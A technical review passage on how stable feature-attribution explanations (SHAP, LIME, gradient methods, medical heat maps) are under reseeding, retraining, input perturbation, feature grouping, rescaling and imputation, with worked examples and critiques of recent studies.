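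Caraker and colleagues cite work by Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) showing that SHAP can misrank features in models with binary inputs. This can happen even in a simple model with two features. One such model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns 0 if $x_2 = 1$ and 4 if $x_2 = 0$. The prediction to explain is the one at $(1,1)$, and the background data consist of all four input combinations, weighted equally.

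The average prediction is 1.5. Fixing only $x_1$ at its actual value moves it to 1, fixing only $x_2$ moves it to 0.5, and fixing both gives 1. Feature 1 therefore contributes −0.5 if it is fixed first and +0.5 if it is fixed second, an average of 0. Feature 2 contributes −1 or 0, an average of −0.5. SHAP thus assigns a score of zero to feature 1, which guarantees the prediction, and a negative score to feature 2, which makes no difference once $x_1 = 1$. The model is a two-level decision tree, well within the range where SHAP is informative. Changing one feature at a time gives results that are easier to interpret. Switching $x_1$ to 0 changes the prediction from 1 to 0, while switching $x_2$ to 0 leaves it at 1.

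## Experiments that repeat an explanation

The theorem about correlated features proves that some rankings must change when a developer retrains the model, but it does not show how often this happens on real data. To measure this, researchers change something that should make no difference, such as a random seed or a barely visible detail of the input, and compute the explanation again.

### The same model and input with a new seed

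*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant called Alice. A neural network rates her a bad credit risk with a probability of 94%. One SHAP run attributes this rating mainly to the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. Another run on the same network and application ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. The paper calls such differences between repeated runs of one method explanation multiplicity.

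Alice is an extreme case. No feature ranked in her top three in more than three of five runs. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

The runs differ mainly because each one draws a fresh sample of 100 background rows from the training data, a size that the official SHAP tutorials also use. In the experiment's dual-seed protocol, one seed controls the training of the model and the other controls the background sample. To measure the explainer's share of the variation, the researchers fix the model and use five explainer seeds, which gives ten pairs of explanations for each person. To measure the model's share, they fix the explainer's settings and vary the training seed. They do both for five types of model on German Credit (988 loan applicants), a diabetes dataset (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people from an American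 census survey) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers).

They compare two explanations in three ways. The simplest is the ordinary distance between the two lists of attributions, $\|\phi - \phi'\|$. The Jaccard distance looks only at which features are in the top three: it is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. Rank-biased overlap takes in the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top:

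$$S = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $A_\ell$ is the share of the top $\ell$ features that the two rankings have in common. With ten features, swapping the first two lowers $S$ from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the last two lowers it by only 0.005.

To judge whether a distance of 0.02 is small, Hwang, Lee and colleagues also simulate random explanations. For distances, they split a total attribution of 0.4 at random among the features, with most of it going to a leading group (a Dirichlet model). For rankings, they randomly shuffle a starting order, with orders that reverse more pairs of features being less likely (a Mallows model). They vary the settings of both simulations and use the lowest typical difference between two random explanations as the threshold.

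By the distance measure, the explanations look very stable: the share of pairs above the threshold rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. The top features tell a different story. These are the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest rates of top-three changes:

| Dataset | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with a different top feature |
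|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

Some of this contrast comes from the thresholds. The distance test is very lenient. For Give Me Some Credit, the paper's formula puts the distance threshold at about 0.125, but explanations from 100 random rows are on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that use all the training data. Two runs are therefore at most 0.02 apart on average, and they would have to differ at least six times as much to fail the test. The top-three test is very strict. Its threshold is below 0.5, so a single changed feature counts as a failure, even if it only moved from third place to fourth. The last column needs no threshold and is the most worrying, because the main reason for these borrowers differs between two runs more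 than four times in ten.

Using more background rows reduces the variation. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. The software evaluated all 1,024 possible groups of this dataset's ten features, so the remaining variation almost certainly comes from the background sample. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 possible groups. Even with all the training data as background, 9% to 13% of the top-three comparisons for its neural networks still differed, because Kernel SHAP also samples the groups. The software's seed does not fully control that step, so the protocol can't separate noise from sampling the background and noise from sampling the groups on German Credit.

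Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but several types of model showed the reverse on Give Me Some Credit. A likely reason is that many confident predictions in that dataset have small attributions that lie close together, so a little noise reorders them. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in the dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so most of the confident predictions are presumably of low risk, and lenders seldom have to explain approvals. Alice's case shows that the explanation of a confident rejection can also be unstable, but not how common this is.

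Another remedy is to replace the random rows with a compressed summary of the training data. K-means clustering, for example, groups similar rows and uses one representative per group. It made repeated runs agree much more closely. However, for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-means explanations had a different top three from the explanation that used all the training data, compared with 6% for random rows. Whether that is an error depends on what the user wanted, because changing the baseline changes what the explanation measures. But a developer who switched to K-means only to make the explanations repeatable would also have changed their content. A newer compression method, Compress Then Explain, stays close to the full-data explanation but is often no more repeatable than random rows.

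These results seem to conflict with *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026), which ran SHAP 50 times per prediction and got practically identical scores on two of its four datasets. The paper measures stability by estimating the spread of each feature's score over the 50 runs and counting how many of the top features have scores that hardly overlap. On the other two datasets, SHAP's scores varied more, but SHAP was still at least as stable as LIME for 74% and 96% of the random forest predictions explained. The main difference in design is that Conti and colleagues used the same background data throughout, while Hwang, Lee and colleagues drew new rows each time.

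A bank can therefore make its SHAP explanations repeatable by always using the same background sample. Alice would then get the same reasons every time, though a different sample of 100 customers would have given her different ones. A fixed background doesn't make LIME repeatable, because LIME draws new altered copies of the input on every run. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this variation by rerunning LIME on the same document image and averaging the rank correlations between the runs.

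### The same data with a retrained model

Whether the training seed or the explainer seed matters more depends on the data. In the dual-seed experiments, retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and the background sample caused more on the two large ones. A control experiment by Caraker and colleagues fits this pattern. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients, they explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples, then explained 20 retrained networks. They call a pair of features unstable if more than 10% of the runs rank the two features in the opposite order from the majority. New background samples made 11% of the pairs unstable, and retraining made 87% unstable. This comparison uses the average importance of each feature across many patients, which probably smooths out some of the explainer noise in individual patients' explanations.

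To see how common the problem is, the same researchers surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of examples. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they calculated the flip rate, which is the share of models that rank the pair in the less common order. If 14 models rank income above debt and 6 do the opposite, the flip rate is 30%. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ranked it in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 were unstable, or 68% (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%).

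The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. A dataset fails if even one pair of features is unstable, and that pair may be the 40th and 41st most important features, which few readers look at. Datasets with more features also have more pairs and so more chances to fail. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of showing three or more models that differ from the majority. (Elsewhere the paper gives this chance as 60%, which is the figure for a true rate of 15%.) But a pair with a true flip rate of 5%, which is stable by the survey's own standard, still has a 7.5% chance of being flagged as unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were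 independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. The true share of unstable datasets could therefore be lower than 68% as well as higher. Varying the depth and number of trees on eight of the datasets gave shares from 50% to 75%.

Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a set of Lending Club loans, an applicant's age has a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit history, but age is about three times as important to the models, and the order of the two never flips. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and are almost equally important. Their order flips in 48% of the comparisons.

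The consequences for individuals are harder to judge. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which few applicants would mind much because both reasons mean that they don't earn enough.

The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of 25 models, and the measured benefit varies a lot. In one simulation, flips among correlated features fell below 1%, lower than in the simulation described earlier. On German Credit, the flip rate for one pair, type of job and owning a telephone, fell from 40% (two models out of five) to zero. On a Taiwanese credit card dataset, the average flip rate for correlated pairs was 4% after averaging, but the rate for one pair of monthly bills was still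 16%.

The worst breast cancer pair hardly improved until the averages were large:

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero in the last column is probably uninformative. The researchers trained only 50 models, so there is only one way to average 50 different ones, and no second average to compare it with. The formula for the required number of models is more useful. If the attributions are roughly normal, a single-model flip rate of 44.8% means that the true gap is about 0.13 times the spread, and bringing the flip rate below 5% would take about 160 models. For features this similar, reporting a tie takes less computation and is more honest.

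### A slightly different input

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of how fast an explanation changes as the input moves. It is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The formula finds the input $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ where the attributions change most relative to the change in the input. For explainers such as LIME, the search has to be by trial and error because the whole procedure is not differentiable. The original experiments estimated $\hat{L}$ at 100 test points on each of several standard classification datasets, and the paper concluded that most methods of the time were not robust.

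No value of $\hat{L}$ is acceptable for every purpose, so researchers use it to compare methods. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021), for instance, treats the method with the lower value as more robust. This comparison is risky when the methods use different units, because dividing every attribution by ten also divides $\hat{L}$ by ten without changing any ranking. Randomness in the explainer can also inflate $\hat{L}$. If LIME gives slightly different scores on every run, two almost identical inputs will also get slightly different scores, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the inputs produces a huge number that has nothing to do with the input. Conti and colleagues also relay Agarwal and colleagues' objection that the measure assumes the model behaves similarly on neighbouring inputs. The alternatives from Agarwal and colleagues divide the change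 in the explanation by the change in the model's output or internal state.

A one-feature model shows how unstable a gradient can be even when the predictions are almost a straight line:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The sine term never moves the prediction more than 0.01 away from $x$, but it oscillates at 1,000 radians per unit of $x$, so the slope ranges from −9 to 11. At $x = 0$ the prediction is 0 and the gradient is 11. At $x = 0.00314$ the prediction is 0.00314 and the gradient is −9. If two applicants with these nearly identical values of $x$ read the gradient as advice, one would conclude that raising $x$ helps a great deal and the other that it hurts. The local Lipschitz measure around $x = 0$ is about 7,200.

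Both gradients are correct. They describe what happens over a distance of about a thousandth, while the applicant probably cares about larger changes. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives an attribution equal to the prediction, so it stays within 0.01 of $x$. For SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged slope is

$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ the averaged slope still runs from about −5 to 7, but with $\sigma = 0.003$ it stays between 0.89 and 1.11. The stability of the explanation depends on a setting that is not part of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general version of this for SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME. The explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, so doubling the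 noise halves the bound.

Trained models are usually less jagged than this one, but by varying amounts. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* uses the probability that a model changes smoothly between nearby inputs to derive a minimum probability that an explainer such as SHAP gives those inputs similar explanations.

Text has no obvious counterpart to moving an input by 0.003, so Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases of film reviews in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. Their stability score is the average similarity of the SHAP values for pairs of texts with the same label. This is a doubtful standard because two reviews may be favourable for different reasons, such as "hilarious" in one and "moving" in the other, and good explanations of them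 should then differ. Sakib, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is also affected by noise from the explainer.

### Medical images

Noise is a practical concern in medicine, where scanners differ and hospitals compress their files. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested ten explanation methods on eight image classifiers. They compared the heat maps before and after JPEG compression, reduced contrast and speckle noise. They also ran an attack that adjusts each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The attack searches for the adjustment that most reduces the scores of the highest-ranked pixels without changing the predicted class.

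These are their results for the ResNet50 network on photographs of skin lesions. Structural similarity compares two heat maps roughly as a human eye would. Identical maps have a structural similarity of 1 and a pixel distance of 0.

| Change to the image | Accuracy (0.91 before) | Similarity, Grad-CAM++ | Similarity, SmoothGrad | Pixel distance, Grad-CAM++ | Pixel distance, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
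| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 25.9 | 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 25.3 | 9.6 |
| Attack (100 images) | same predictions | 0.53 | 0.62 | 50.1 | 9.5 |

Which of two explanation methods is more stable can depend on the measure. Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad by structural similarity but less stable by pixel distance. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, LibraGrad kept the highlighted regions in place better than AttnLRP under compression and speckle noise, but AttnLRP had much smaller pixel distances.

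JPEG compression and speckle noise each lowered this network's accuracy by well over ten points, so many of the predictions must have changed, and a changed prediction ought to have a changed explanation. Lower contrast is a fairer test because it barely affects accuracy, and the Grad-CAM++ maps for ResNet50 stayed very similar under it. The clearest evidence in these experiments of explanations changing without a good reason comes from ConvNeXt, another network in the study. Its accuracy was 0.93 both before and after the contrast was lowered, but the similarity of its Grad-CAM++ maps was only 0.58.

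Oddly, SmoothGrad's scores are practically the same whether the image has lost a little contrast, picked up speckle noise or undergone a deliberate attack. SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so two runs on one unchanged photograph would also differ, and that difference may be most of what the table measures. If so, the corruptions hardly affect SmoothGrad, and it is more robust than its score of 0.62 indicates. Rerunning it on the clean images with a new seed would show whether this is the case. Repetto and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, which is plausible on these figures.

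The choice of dataset can also matter. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) leaves out a collection of children's chest X-rays because the scores on it varied too much. Repetto and colleagues use that collection as one of their three datasets.

A stability score also depends on which method produced the heat maps. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. They left the images alone and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The score is the overlap between the highlighted areas, from 0 to 1:

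| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could therefore make InceptionV3 look better by reporting only the LayerCAM results. The paper overstates the difference when it calls this a complete reversal, because ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. The gap between the other two networks under Grad-CAM++ is also small compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of about 0.17. In addition, fine-tuning is meant to change which parts of an image a network uses, so a low overlap may accurately reflect that the network has learned something. The paper is still right to recommend naming the explanation method in any claim about stability.

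### Explanations that are stable and wrong

Repeating an explanation can expose an error but cannot rule one out. If two runs are supposed to estimate the same SHAP values but rank different features first, at least one of them has the order wrong. Runs that agree may still have the same error. In the small decision tree at the end of the previous section, there are only two features, so SHAP values can be computed without sampling. They are exactly the same every time, including the zero for the feature that guarantees the prediction.

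The scores that researchers use for stability also don't measure whether an explanation is correct. Conti and colleagues prove that their score approaches its maximum when an explainer's results settle on the true importance of each feature. But the proof requires only that the results settle on distinct values, so the score also approaches its maximum when those values are wrong. Elangovan and Ting note that their overlap scores measure consistency and not clinical correctness, so a heat map that highlights the same healthy part of the lung before and after fine-tuning would get a perfect score of 1.

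## Experiments that change how the data is prepared

Developers usually prepare data before giving it to a model, for example by sorting ages into groups, rescaling some numbers and filling in missing values. They do this for reasons unrelated to explanations, but each of these steps can change an explanation.

Suppose a lender's score is 0.02 times the applicant's age, and its four applicants are 30, 40, 50 and 40 years old. For a linear score, SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the feature's difference from its average, which is 40. The 30-year-old's age therefore gets an attribution of $0.02 \times (30 - 40) = -0.20$. If a preparation step replaces every age below 50 with 35 and every other age with 55, the average is still 40, but the 30-year-old enters the formula as 35, and the attribution shrinks to $0.02 \times (35 - 40) = -0.10$.

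| Actual age | Score, raw ages | Attribution, raw ages | Score, grouped ages | Attribution, grouped ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 40 (two customers) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

Grouping the ages changes the scores even though the formula stays the same. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender rejects the 30-year-old either way, but rejects both 40-year-olds only when the ages are grouped. The stand-in values also affect the attributions. If the lender replaced the lower ages with their actual average, about 36.7, the 30-year-old's attribution would be −0.07.

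### Age and race in census data

Hwang and colleagues measured such effects on two datasets of American census survey records from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and eight features, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features, and the model predicts whether a person has public health insurance. For the age experiments, they used the income data and grouped ages into ranges with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. They trained a new XGBoost model on each version and computed its SHAP values.

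As the number of age ranges grew, the average attribution of age rose, and age became the top feature for many more people. Among people for whom age ranked first on the raw data, grouping ages into ranges often moved it down by three to five places. In extreme cases its rank changed by 20 places. The income data has only eight features, so a change of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each yes/no column of a categorical feature separately. A fall of that size may therefore move age below only a few of the eight features.

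Each version had its own model, so much of this change probably reflects real differences between the models. A model given only whether someone is under 50 can learn less from age than a model given the exact year, and a faithful explanation should attribute less to age as a result. Hwang and colleagues also kept a model fixed and changed only the ages it received. For one person, sorting ages into 12 ranges lowered the attribution of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first to fifth in the ranking of features.

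Merging the race categories into White and everyone else barely lowered the average attribution of race in the income data, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. Merging them into Asian and everyone else lowered both figures. Yet among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average attribution was higher than before the merger, which an average over everyone would not have shown.

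In the insurance data, putting White and Black respondents into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. A model cannot tell two groups apart by a code they share, but it may still do so through other features that correlate with race. Hwang and colleagues found that merging shifts importance from race to other features. A race attribution near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the merged groups alike. (Someone can also choose the groups in order to mislead an auditor, which the section on deliberate manipulation covers.)

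### A noise floor

Kernel SHAP and LIME both draw random samples, so a change in attribution after grouping could be noise. Patel (2026) measured this noise in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* and attributed a change to grouping only if it was larger than the noise.

The experiment used a 1994 census extract and a random forest of 200 trees that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Patel trained the forest once and kept it fixed. A preparation step then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range, using three, five or ten ranges that were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people. Patel applied Kernel SHAP and LIME to the same 120 people under each of these six conditions. To measure how much age's attribution changes through randomness alone (the floor), Patel also reran each explainer on the raw ages with new seeds. The median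 change was 0.00036 for Kernel SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME.

| Age ranges | SHAP: median change | SHAP: multiple of floor | LIME: median change | LIME: multiple of floor | People with a new predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 | 7 of 120 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 1 |
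| 3, equal headcount | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 5, equal headcount | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 10, equal headcount | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 1 |

SHAP exceeded its floor in all six conditions, but LIME did so only in the two with three age ranges. Without the floor, a researcher could have reported that grouping changes LIME explanations in every condition. The low LIME ratios mean that a user who ran LIME once on each version, with different seeds, could not distinguish the effect of grouping from the noise. Grouping may still have had an effect, because Patel compared raw and grouped ages under the same seed, which cancels most of the noise.

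The SHAP floor may be too low for many users. It appears to include only the noise from sampling groups of features, with the same 40 background people in every run. If the attribution of age varied across background people with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 40 of them would have a standard error of about 0.008, which is larger than the effect of grouping in five of the six conditions. The real spread could be smaller, but an analyst who draws a new background sample for each explanation needs a floor that includes this noise.

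The average shift in ages does not determine how much attributions change. With three ranges, both grouping methods shifted ages by 6.4 years on average, but SHAP attributions changed more than three times as much with equal-width ranges. The lowest equal-width range covers everyone up to 41, so the forest receives an age of 29 for both an 18-year-old and a 41-year-old. Its predictions presumably change a lot between those ages.

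Standard checks on the model would not have revealed any of this. One common measure of accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner, was 0.914 on raw ages and never fell below 0.909. Depending on the condition, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class while the change in their SHAP attribution for age was larger than 95% of the changes between seeds.

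Grouping hardly changed the order of the features. The median correlation between a person's rankings before and after grouping was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the typical person kept the same top three. This conflicts less with the large rank shifts in the Virginia data than it seems to, because Patel counted each categorical feature once, and a correlation over 12 features changes little when one of them moves a place or two. With three equal-width ranges, the rank of age still changed for 80% of people under SHAP. Someone who compares the sizes of the attributions would notice the effect of grouping, but someone who reads only the top three features probably would not.

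### What an explanation of grouped data describes

Patel also proved what Kernel SHAP computes when a grouping step $q$ sits in front of a frozen model $f$. Write $[x_S, b]$ for the mixed input that takes the features in $S$ from the person $x$ and the rest from a background person $b$. With $B$ as the set of background people, the marginal approach gives

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\big(q([x_S, b])\big)$$

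The grouping step changes only the age column and looks only at age when it does so. Grouping the ages after mixing therefore gives the same input as grouping them before mixing:

$$q([x_S, b]) = [q(x)_S,\, q(b)]$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\big([q(x)_S,\, q(b)]\big)$$

This is $v(S)$ for the original model at the grouped input, with a grouped background. SHAP values depend only on $v(S)$, so the attributions are identical. Patel checked this on 12 people under two conditions and found a difference of exactly zero. In the lending example, explaining "group the ages, then multiply by 0.02" for the 30-year-old is the same as explaining "multiply by 0.02" for a 35-year-old among customers aged 35, 35, 55 and 35.

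The proof works for any preparation step that handles each column separately. It does not apply to the conditional approach, because knowing a person is exactly 30 may reveal more about their other features than knowing they are under 50.

LIME has no such identity. It creates altered copies with ages near the raw age and fits a straight line to those ages, even though the predictions come from grouped ages. If all the copies in the lending example are younger than 50, each has a score of 0.70 and the fitted slope is 0. If LIME instead explains the original formula for a 35-year-old, the slope is 0.02. In Patel's experiment, the two procedures gave coefficients that differed by up to 0.016.

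This may be why LIME responded less to grouping, since a line fitted across several steps smooths them out. Completeness is another possible reason. When a prediction changes, the SHAP values must change too, unless the average prediction moves by the same amount, while LIME can absorb the change in the intercept of its line. The data fits this second account fairly well. Across people, the change in the age attribution correlated with the change in prediction at 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP and about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's greater noise could also be hiding an effect of similar size. Patel could not separate these accounts and proposed varying LIME's neighbourhood width to do so.

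LIME's usual quality measure, which shows how well the straight line fits the model's predictions, did not reveal the change. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition. The standard LIME software also sorts each numerical feature into four ranges by default. Patel switched this off, but users who keep the default may be explaining grouped ages without knowing it.

Whether a changed SHAP value is an error depends on which calculation produced the decision. If the lender groups ages before scoring every applicant, the formula uses 35 as the 30-year-old's age, and −0.10 is correct. If the lender scores raw ages and groups them only for the explanation, −0.10 explains a score that no applicant received. SHAP works correctly in both cases, but in the second the lender has applied it to the wrong calculation.

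Checking for completeness reveals that mistake. The average score plus the attribution is $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$, but the applicant scored 0.60. Hwang and colleagues used a weaker check they call fidelity, which only requires the reconstructed score to lead to the same decision as the original. With a cut-off of 0.75, the misleading explanation passes, because 0.60 and 0.70 both mean rejection. An auditor should therefore ask for the exact score as well as the decision. Patel recommends recording the preparation steps with every explanation, which would also show the reader whether "age" means a year or a range.

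### Rescaled inputs

Grouping discards information, so some change in the explanation is to be expected. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, instead added a constant to every input, which discards no information, and used these shifts to argue that several popular methods were unreliable. They proposed a requirement called input invariance: a change to the data that does not affect the model's predictions should not affect the explanations either.

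The model $f(x) = 2x$ outputs 2 at $x = 1$. If someone adds 3 to every input and subtracts 6 from the model's output to compensate, the input becomes 4 and the output is still $2 \times 4 - 6 = 2$. The gradient is 2 in both versions. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ before the shift and $2 \times 4 = 8$ after it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 also changes from 2 to 8.

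Kindermans and colleagues tested explanation methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They shifted the brightness scale so that it ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjusted the first layer to cancel the shift. The gradient maps stayed the same, but the gradient-times-input maps changed. The Integrated Gradients maps changed when the baseline was all zeros, because zero meant black on the old scale and white on the new one. They did not change when the baseline was the darkest value in the data.

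The natural reply is that whoever shifts the data must shift the baseline too. In the small example, a baseline of 0 on the old scale becomes 3 on the new one, and Integrated Gradients gives $2 \times (4 - 3) = 2$, as before. The value of 8 was correct for a different baseline, because 0 on the new scale is −3 on the old one.

Sundararajan and Najmi state this as a formal condition called affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units and zero point change, provided that the input, baseline and model all change together. Their example is temperature. If a model returns 0.1 for each degree Celsius, an input of 20°C has an attribution of 2 relative to a baseline of 0°C. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68 and the baseline is 32, and the attribution is still $0.1 \times (68 - 32)/1.8 = 2$. If the baseline were left at 0, now meaning 0°F, the attribution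 would be 3.8.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had already proved, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, that a family of methods based on paths from a baseline to the input meets this condition. A new unit that multiplies every distance by $c$ also divides the gradient by $c$, so the two effects cancel. A shift has no effect because only the difference between the input and the baseline matters. For SHAP, the result also follows from the argument about grouped ages, with $q$ as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The plain gradient does not meet the condition, because converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit would divide it by 1.8. It passed the test by Kindermans and colleagues because they only shifted the data.

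*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) repeated the digit experiment and shifted the zero baseline along with the data. This restored the original explanation when every pixel shifted by the same amount, but Tan reports that it did not when the shift formed a cross on the image. Algebraically, shifting the baseline restores the explanation for any pattern of shift, as long as the adjusted network cancels the shift exactly. A convolutional layer cannot cancel a cross exactly because it applies the same correction at every position. The cross result is therefore more likely to come from an imperfect adjustment, or some other flaw in the experiment, than to be a real exception.

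The original criticism still holds only as a warning about default settings. Many pipelines standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A baseline of zero then represents an average person, whereas on raw data it represents a newborn. In the lending example, the 30-year-old's attribution would be −0.20 with standardised ages and +0.60 with raw ages, even though the developer left the baseline at zero both times.

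### Filled-in values

Many models cannot accept blanks, so developers fill them with plausible values, a step called imputation. The simplest method inserts the feature's average. In the lending example, an applicant who leaves the age field blank would then get an age attribution of zero.

In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues proved this for linear regression with one feature. It follows that missing values in the test data lower the feature's overall importance. If 40% of the ages are missing at random and the coefficient stays the same, the average absolute SHAP value falls by about 40%.

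They also suggest that blanks in the training data can raise the feature's importance, because filling them with the average makes the feature vary less. This can happen by chance, but there is no general tendency. A row filled with the average adds nothing to the feature's variance or its covariance with the outcome, so the fitted slope is exactly the slope from the complete rows. If values are missing completely at random and the errors are symmetric, that slope is as likely to be too low as too high.

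For their experiments, Vo and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the values in several public datasets and filled them in by six methods. They took the SHAP values of a linear regression on the complete data as the truth and calculated the mean squared difference from them. Here are some of their results for California house prices:

| Treatment of blanks | Prediction error, 20% missing | SHAP error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | SHAP error, 80% missing |
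|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature average | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| MICE (predicts each feature from the others in turn) | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| DIMV (assumes a joint normal distribution) | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| missForest (predicts blanks with random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| No imputation, XGBoost | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |

With 20% of the data missing, missForest predicted best, but DIMV's SHAP values were closer to the truth. Latitude was the most important feature on the complete data, but income ranked first under every treatment of the incomplete data. The choice of imputation method mattered much less on a diabetes dataset, where the SHAP errors of all six methods were between 0.016 and 0.021 with 20% of the data missing.

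Some of the California figures are odd, so their exact values may not be reliable. Most prediction errors barely rise when the share of missing values goes from 20% to 80%, and the SHAP error for the feature average even falls.

XGBoost can handle missing values without imputation. Vo and colleagues compare SHAP values from XGBoost used this way with those from a linear regression, and conclude that using XGBoost this way seriously harms explanations. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because two types of model can use the same features differently even when no data is missing. XGBoost's SHAP error is nearly the same at missing rates of 20% and 80%, so most of it probably comes from the change of model. XGBoost trained on the complete data would have been a better reference.

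Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability* (2024) by using random forests throughout. They deleted 10%, 50% or 70% of the training values in three small datasets, filled the blanks using up to seven methods and left the test data complete. The SHAP values moved further from the originals as more data went missing, except with one method on one dataset. When the chance of a blank depended on the missing value itself, as when high earners leave out their income, inserting averages distorted the SHAP values most.

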